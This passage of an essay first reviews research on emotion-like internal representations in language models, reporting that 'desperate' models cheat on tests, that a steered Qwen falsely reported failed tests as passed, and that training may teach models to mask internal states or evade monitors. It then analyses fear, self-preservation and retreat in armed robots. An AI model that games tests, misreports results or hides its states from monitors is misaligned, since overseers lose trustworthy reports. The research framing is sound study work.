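In Qwen, the reading began to diverge between cheating and honest runs about five turns before the cheating. In a random pair of one cheating run and one honest run, the reading rises more in the cheating run about 77% of the time. But in 73% of the honest runs, the reading at some point reached the level at which cheating runs cheated, so a fixed alarm level would produce many false alarms. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues recommend watching for a rise within each run. Even this method would fail in GPT-OSS-20B, where the reading was high in failing runs whether or not they went on to cheat.

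A desperation alarm would also miss some destructive actions, because in the Mythos Preview sessions representations of positive emotions grew stronger before such actions and those of negative emotions grew weaker. An alarm for "afraid" might go off when the model is working well, for example when a user reports a dangerous overdose. Like a safety governor, such an alarm can't rely on intensity alone.

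### Training for calm

If desperation leads models to cheat, developers could train them to stay calm when they fail. Anthropic proposes teaching models not to associate failed tests with desperation, and including more examples of people coping well under pressure in the pretraining text. But "calm" is too vague a target. In Anthropic's own experiments, adding the "calm" representation reduced blackmail, while adding the "peaceful" or "relaxed" representation increased destructive actions in a later model.

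Too much calm can also lead a model to treat a failure as a success. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted their vector at twice the strength, Qwen stopped cheating altogether, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a test had passed just after being told that the test had failed. Its scores on ordinary ability tests fell only modestly, and it still solved the version of the task that had an honest solution, so a developer who checked only those results might have thought the model was safe.

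Instead of steering, Jhaveri and colleagues trained copies of Gemma in five ways. They then gave each copy the same conversation, in which the original model's answers were rejected seven times. The table shows how much less often each copy misbehaved and how its ability to repair a calculation error changed. "Review" means the training included examples of finding and fixing mistakes.

| Training | Misbehaviour (percentage points) | Repairing errors (percentage points) |
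|---|---|---|
| Calm solutions, with review | −18.5 | +3.3 to +5.5 |
| Neutral solutions, with review | −16.3 | About the same |
| Calm solutions, no review | −11.7 | −2.0 to −3.2 |
| A joyful character | −29.2 | −5.2 |
| Documents presenting failure in a new light | −39.1 | −22.7 |

The two methods that reduced misbehaviour most also damaged error correction most, and they were the only ones that clearly reduced the extra misbehaviour caused by rejection. The other three improved the model's behaviour in general, after neutral replies as well as rejections. A calm tone made little difference to how much frustration the model showed, while practice at finding mistakes determined whether it could still correct them. It therefore seems better for developers to teach a model what to do after a failure than to be cheerful about failing.

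If a language model controlled a delivery robot, training the model to treat a slip on the steps as unimportant would have the same drawback as wishful thinking in EMA, because it would remove the caution along with the panic.

### Suppressing the expression of emotion

Developers can also train a model to stop showing distress, and this appears to be easy. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) reports that training on 280 pairs of better and worse replies reduced the share of Gemma's responses that were highly frustrated from 35% to 0.3%. The paper still favors addressing the problem earlier in training.

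Anthropic warns that training a model to hide emotion may leave the underlying representation in place and teach the model to mask its internal states, which could lead to other kinds of deception. The experiments so far don't confirm this prediction, but they do show that a calm tone is poor evidence of a calm state, since the desperate model wrote calmly while it cheated.

Jhaveri and colleagues' results suggest that training can change a model's internal state as well as its tone. On identical conversations, all five trained copies gave calmer replies and had lower internal readings of frustration and desperation. The joyful character's replies showed 44% less frustration than the original model's, but the training removed only about a quarter of the rise in the desperation reading that rejection had caused. Comparing replies with internal readings would help a developer notice when a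 model has learned to sound better than its internal state suggests.

That comparison works only if the internal readings stay reliable. If developers rewarded a model for low desperation readings, it might learn to represent the same situation in a way the vector doesn't detect. Anthropic used internal readings to find problems during the training of Mythos Preview, including badly designed tasks, but never as a direct training signal. Engineers who test an off switch while a robot is afraid should also avoid using fear readings as a direct training signal, because they need a measure of fear that the robot hasn't learned to satisfy.

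## Threat appraisal and retreat in military systems

Hinton's example of a frightened machine was a battle robot, and engineered fear could do the most harm to bystanders in war. A delivery robot that fears for itself may step away from a technician, but an armed robot can also shoot whatever frightens it, including a civilian such as a farmer.

### Reasons to retreat

One reason to make a military machine retreat is its price. The MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed American drone, costs about $30 million, and in April 2025 the Associated Press reported that Houthi forces in Yemen had shot down seven Reapers in under six weeks. A destroyed machine also can't finish its mission. If a drone comes down intact, the enemy can study it, as Iran did after capturing an American RQ-170 stealth drone in December 2011.

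These reasons can conflict. Once capture is likely, the owner may want the machine to wipe its memory or destroy itself, but a machine with a built-in survival drive would let itself be captured instead. A commander may also want to sacrifice a machine, for example by sending it ahead to draw fire away from soldiers. These reasons therefore support a machine protecting itself as much as its commander wants and no more, just as a delivery robot should avoid damage only as far as its owner would.

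### Arkin's case against self-protection

The roboticist Ronald Arkin begins his argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* with the fact that armies can replace machines. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching figure is an enemy may die if they wait to find out. A robot in the same position risks only itself, so it can hold fire. Arkin writes that armed robots don't need self-preservation "as a foremost drive, if at all", and that a commander can sacrifice them without reservation. He has also argued that such a robot should value civilians' lives above its own existence.

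Arkin also argues that designers can leave out the emotions that cloud soldiers' judgement. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which about 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to say so as those with low levels. The survey is better evidence for leaving out anger than for leaving out fear. On fear, Arkin quotes the philosopher Michael Walzer, who thought that fear and hysteria push soldiers towards crimes.

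However, a frightened soldier may well freeze or hide instead of shooting, which endangers the soldier more than anyone else. Arkin also cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, in which only 15% said they had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had the chance. Arkin doesn't attribute their reluctance to fear, and historians have since questioned the figures.

The danger to others is clearer when people believe they are under attack and have a weapon ready. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Arkin cites this as a possible case of "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information into what they already believe. He thinks robots need not make this mistake. But a robot without fear could still make it if its software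 gave too much weight to its first guess.

### When self-defence favours firing

A simple calculation shows how much self-protection matters. Suppose a robot sees a person approaching who may be about to destroy it. Let *p* be the chance that the person is hostile, *S* the value the designer puts on the robot, and *C* the harm of killing a civilian. Assume that a hostile person will destroy the robot unless it fires, and that firing always prevents this.

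If the robot fires, its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*, because it may have killed a civilian. If it holds fire, its expected loss is *p* × *S*, because it may lose itself. Firing has the lower expected loss when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *S*)

A numerical example illustrates Arkin's argument. With *C* = 100 and *S* = 1, the robot fires only if it is more than 99% sure that the person is hostile. With *S* = 50, the threshold falls to 67%, so the robot will fire even when there is nearly a one in three chance that the person is a civilian. If *S* is zero, the robot never fires to save itself.

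The designer can't use the machine's purchase price for *S*. American regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million when they assess safety rules. If *C* were $13 million and *S* were the $30 million price of a Reaper, the threshold would be 13/43, or about 30%, and the machine would shoot people who were probably civilians. The law of war doesn't allow that. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian if they doubt whether the person is one.

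A low *S* isn't enough if the robot places a high value on its mission. A robot that places no value on itself but has a mission worth 50 still loses 50 if someone destroys it, so instrumental self-preservation leads it to fire at the same 67% threshold. For Arkin's argument to work, the designer has to keep both the mission's value and the machine's own value out of the decision to shoot in self-defence. The argument also doesn't cover a robot that is guarding people, since *S* would then include their lives.

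### Adding a way out

So far the robot can only fire or wait. Suppose it can also withdraw safely, with a loss *R* from the delay or the abandoned mission. It should withdraw when *R* is lower than both the expected loss from waiting and the expected loss from firing. The table uses *C* = 100 and *R* = 5.

| Value of the machine (*S*) | No way out: fires above | With a way out: withdraws between | With a way out: fires above |
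|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | Never | 99% |
| 10 | 91% | 50% and 95% | 95% |
| 50 | 67% | 10% and 95% | 95% |
| 100 | 50% | 5% and 95% | 95% |

When withdrawing is worthwhile, the firing threshold is 1 − *R*/*C*, which doesn't depend on *S*. Raising *S*, the value assigned to the robot's own survival, then makes it withdraw sooner but not fire sooner. If the robot has no way out, raising *S* does make it fire sooner. With the same software and *S* = 50, a robot that backs away from a crowd on an open street might therefore fire on that crowd in a dead end.

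A higher penalty for withdrawing also makes shooting more likely. If the penalty is 20 instead of 5, the robot with *S* = 50 fires above 80%. Even when withdrawing is easy, it fires at a lower threshold than the robot with *S* = 1, which hardly protects itself. The option to retreat makes a self-protective robot much less dangerous, but Arkin's robot is still the safer of the two.

A designer can improve on both by separating retreat from firing in the software. The fear signal can make the robot move, but the code that authorizes firing never receives that signal or the value assigned to the robot. A cornered robot then waits instead of firing to protect itself, and its owner may lose it. Appraisal theory gives another reason to separate them, because a robot that comes to rate itself as more powerful may shift from escaping a threat to removing it.

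### A governor and a model of guilt

Arkin's laboratory built two mechanisms for restraining an armed robot. The first is the ethical governor, which Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) describe in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*. It sits between the robot's decision to use lethal force and its weapons, and works as follows:

1. The robot proposes a lethal response to the situation.
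2. The governor checks the response against a set of constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules for the mission.
3. If the response is permissible, the robot may carry it out.
4. If not, the governor replaces it with the "null response", which means not firing.
5. It then notifies the robot's planning software, so that the robot can find another plan, and warns the operator about the possible violation.

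The governor resembles a hard safety rule more than an emotion. It can only block lethal actions, so a fault in the robot's planner can't make the robot fire unless the governor also fails. One simulated test was loosely based on a 2006 case in which American forces held fire on Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery.

The second mechanism, which Arkin calls the ethical adaptor, is an engineered emotion. It uses a mathematical model of guilt that the psychologists Dirk Smits and Paul De Boeck developed for people. If the robot's weapons cause more damage than expected, its guilt level rises and its behaviour changes to make a repeat less likely. In the version that Arkin's laboratory simulated, the robot loses access to its more destructive weapons as its guilt level passes successive thresholds. The level can't fall during the mission, so the robot can't lift the restriction itself.

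The adaptor reacts only after the first victims are dead. Because it responds to *unexpected* damage, it would also do little about a robot that killed ten civilians after correctly predicting that it would. And it depends on the robot detecting whom it has hit, which is hard from the air or after a building has collapsed. An ordinary rule that locked weapons after an error would face the same problems, so the guilt model's main contribution may be its graduated response.

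Still, the adaptor is a better pattern for military emotion than Hinton's frightened robot. It is triggered by harm to other people, and it can only restrain the robot. A designer could limit fear in the same way, allowing it to make the robot withdraw, ask for help or lock a weapon, but never unlock one. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) argue that robots will need moral standards in civilian work too, including eldercare and childcare.

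### Identifying the target

Critics reply that Arkin's argument assumes a solution to the hardest problem, distinguishing fighters from civilians. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, for example, has long argued that machines can't do this reliably, and that waiting is little use if a robot still can't tell them apart afterward. Arkin partly agrees. He lists better ways of telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining", and says it is too early to know whether his approach will succeed.

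Even an accurate recognition system can produce a low *p*. Suppose a village has 100 fighters and 1,900 civilians, and the system classifies 95% of each group correctly. It flags 95 fighters and 95 civilians, so a flagged person has only a 50% chance of being a fighter. If its accuracy rises to 99%, it flags 99 fighters and 19 civilians, and *p* rises to 84%. A robot with *S* = 50 and no way to retreat would then fire on all 118 people if each seemed to threaten it, while a robot with *S* = 1 would fire on none of them.

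Low self-regard therefore protects civilians only if the robot's confidence estimates are accurate. If its software reports a 99.5% chance that a person is a combatant whenever the true chance is 80%, both robots will fire, and one in five of the people they shoot will be a civilian. Better recognition of uniforms and rifles won't fully solve this problem, because a farmer may own a rifle, and a fighter who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target.

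Human soldiers make these mistakes too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 and argues for keeping human judgement in decisions about autonomous weapons. Arkin could use such an error to argue for machines, because they don't tire and have no lives to lose. But these advantages help only if machines identify people at least as well as a tired soldier does.

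Faster targeting makes it harder for people to check targets. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports on a hearing in Washington in September 2026. Arkin sees an advantage in robots that could combine information much faster than people. His view is compatible with the critics' warning if the robot uses the time it saves to let a person check the target. A machine that doesn't need to protect itself has less reason to hurry, although its commander may still want it to.

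### What current systems do

No public evidence shows that any armed force has fielded a system with an emotion model. Arkin tested the guilt model in simulation. Fielded machines retreat and protect themselves, but their published designs rely on rules and sensors that people would not normally call fear.

The most common example is lost-link behaviour, which is what a drone does when it loses contact with its operator. A Reaper follows a route its crew loaded in advance, typically circling while it tries to reconnect before heading back to base. Many small drones return to their launch point when the signal fails or the battery runs low. These responses are reflexes in Smith and Lazarus's sense, so the drone won't recognize that its usual route home now crosses a new missile site.

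Some weapons don't need to retreat. A loitering munition circles until it finds a target, then destroys itself by hitting it. Some models let the operator call off the attack, and that ability matters more for civilians than whether the munition survives. The small exploding drones common in Ukraine cost around a few hundred dollars each, so a fear module could be an expensive way to save them.

More expensive aircraft have more self-protection. In 2020 the Reaper's manufacturer, General Atomics, tested a pod that detects incoming missiles and releases decoys. The US Air Force also plans to fly uncrewed jets, called collaborative combat aircraft, alongside crewed fighters. It wants them cheap enough that a commander can risk losing some, which would make *S* low but not zero.

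A lack of fear can be an advantage in combat. In a 2020 contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, a program by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. It often attacked head-on at close range, which pilots' training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. A simulated crash hurts nobody, so the result is little evidence of how such a program should fly near people. But an air force that wants to win dogfights may see little reason to build fear into its autonomous aircraft.

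Automatic self-defence can also kill people on the same side. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system misclassified a British Tornado jet as a radar-homing missile. The crew believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen in the jet. They thought their own lives were at stake, which is a much better reason to fire than protecting an uncrewed battery. The designer of an uncrewed battery can choose to let it be hit.

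### Retreat against orders

A retreat drive can make a military machine disobey an order without directly harming anyone. Suppose a commander tells a drone to watch a crossroads until a convoy has passed. The drone is programmed to assign a loss of 50 points to its own destruction and a penalty of 5 to leaving its post. It detects a missile radar and estimates a 20% chance of being destroyed, so its expected loss from staying is 10, and it flies home. The convoy then drives into an ambush that the drone would have seen. The penalty for leaving didn't account for the people in the convoy, whom the commander wanted to protect.

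Ranking orders above self-protection, as for the delivery robot in a fire, would keep the drone at the crossroads. In war, however, the enemy will try to block orders, so the commander has to decide in advance whether a drone that loses contact should return, stay, land or destroy itself. If every drone returns, an enemy can drive them all away with a jammer. Armies respond by making drones that can continue without a link, which weakens the human control that a retreat rule was supposed to preserve.

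Armed forces sometimes have to destroy their own uncrewed aircraft. In September 2009, American operators lost control of a Reaper over Afghanistan and it flew towards the border with Tajikistan, so an American F-15 shot it down. An uncrewed aircraft that treated every missile as a threat would have tried to escape the F-15's missile. Armed forces therefore need a way to switch off self-protection without using the ordinary control link, which may have failed.

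### Enemies who fake threats

An enemy who knows what frightens a machine can use that knowledge to control it, and a more fearful machine is easier to chase away. In the earlier example, a robot that values itself at *S* = 50 withdraws when it thinks the chance of an attack is more than 10%. A cheap transmitter that imitates a missile radar may be enough to raise its estimate above that threshold. If the designer lowers *S* to 10, the threshold rises to 50%, and at *S* = 1 the robot doesn't withdraw at all.

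The enemy can also choose where a retreating drone goes. If a drone always retreats along the same valley, the enemy can fake a threat at one end and put real guns at the other. Something similar may have happened to the captured RQ-170. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran jammed its link so that it would fly home on autopilot, then sent false satellite-navigation signals so that it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the claim remains disputed. But in a 2012 test, University of Texas researchers misled a small drone with fake navigation signals.

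Training a machine to ignore false alarms can lead it to ignore a real attack, because an enemy can fake several attacks before launching a real one. Comparing several kinds of sensor would help, since a transmitter that imitates a missile battery's signals doesn't look like one to a camera. Varying the escape route would make the machine harder to ambush.

An enemy who fakes a threat can do more harm if the robot's fear makes it fire rather than retreat. A needless retreat wastes time and may lose a battle, but firing lets the enemy choose whom the robot kills. In 1982 Israel flew drones over Lebanon's Bekaa Valley to make Syrian air-defence crews switch on their radars and fire, which revealed their positions and used up missiles. An enemy could provoke a fearful robot in the same way, or make it shoot civilians by sending them towards it carrying objects that its software mistakes for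 weapons.

### The rules

Existing rules concentrate on the use of force and barely address retreat. The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request input from its operator, which is a form of deferral.

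The directive is more lenient about self-defence. Its 2023 version exempts some operator-supervised weapons from senior review if they defend uncrewed vehicles against objects such as missiles and drones, but the exemption doesn't cover shooting people. It therefore permits a limited form of fear that leads to firing, where *C* should be close to zero because the target is a machine. But the Tornado's crew died because a system mistook their aircraft for that kind of target.

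No treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed on 21 November 2026 to agree to negotiate a binding one. The convention works by consensus, and opponents included the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement.

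The parties instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the result as a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Neither "appropriate levels" nor "meaningful" specifies how much a machine may do to defend itself, so the experts could usefully address that question.

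The United States and China also discussed the subject in Shenzhen that month. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). During the same trip, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

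Bessent described the agreement on military decisions in a CNBC interview after returning from Shenzhen. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. Bessent's wording leaves the agreement's scope unclear. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Under the first version, a person would have to be involved before a patrol robot shot someone who seemed to threaten it. Under the second, the robot might be free to decide alone, because a single shot at a checkpoint is unlikely to count as a major military action.
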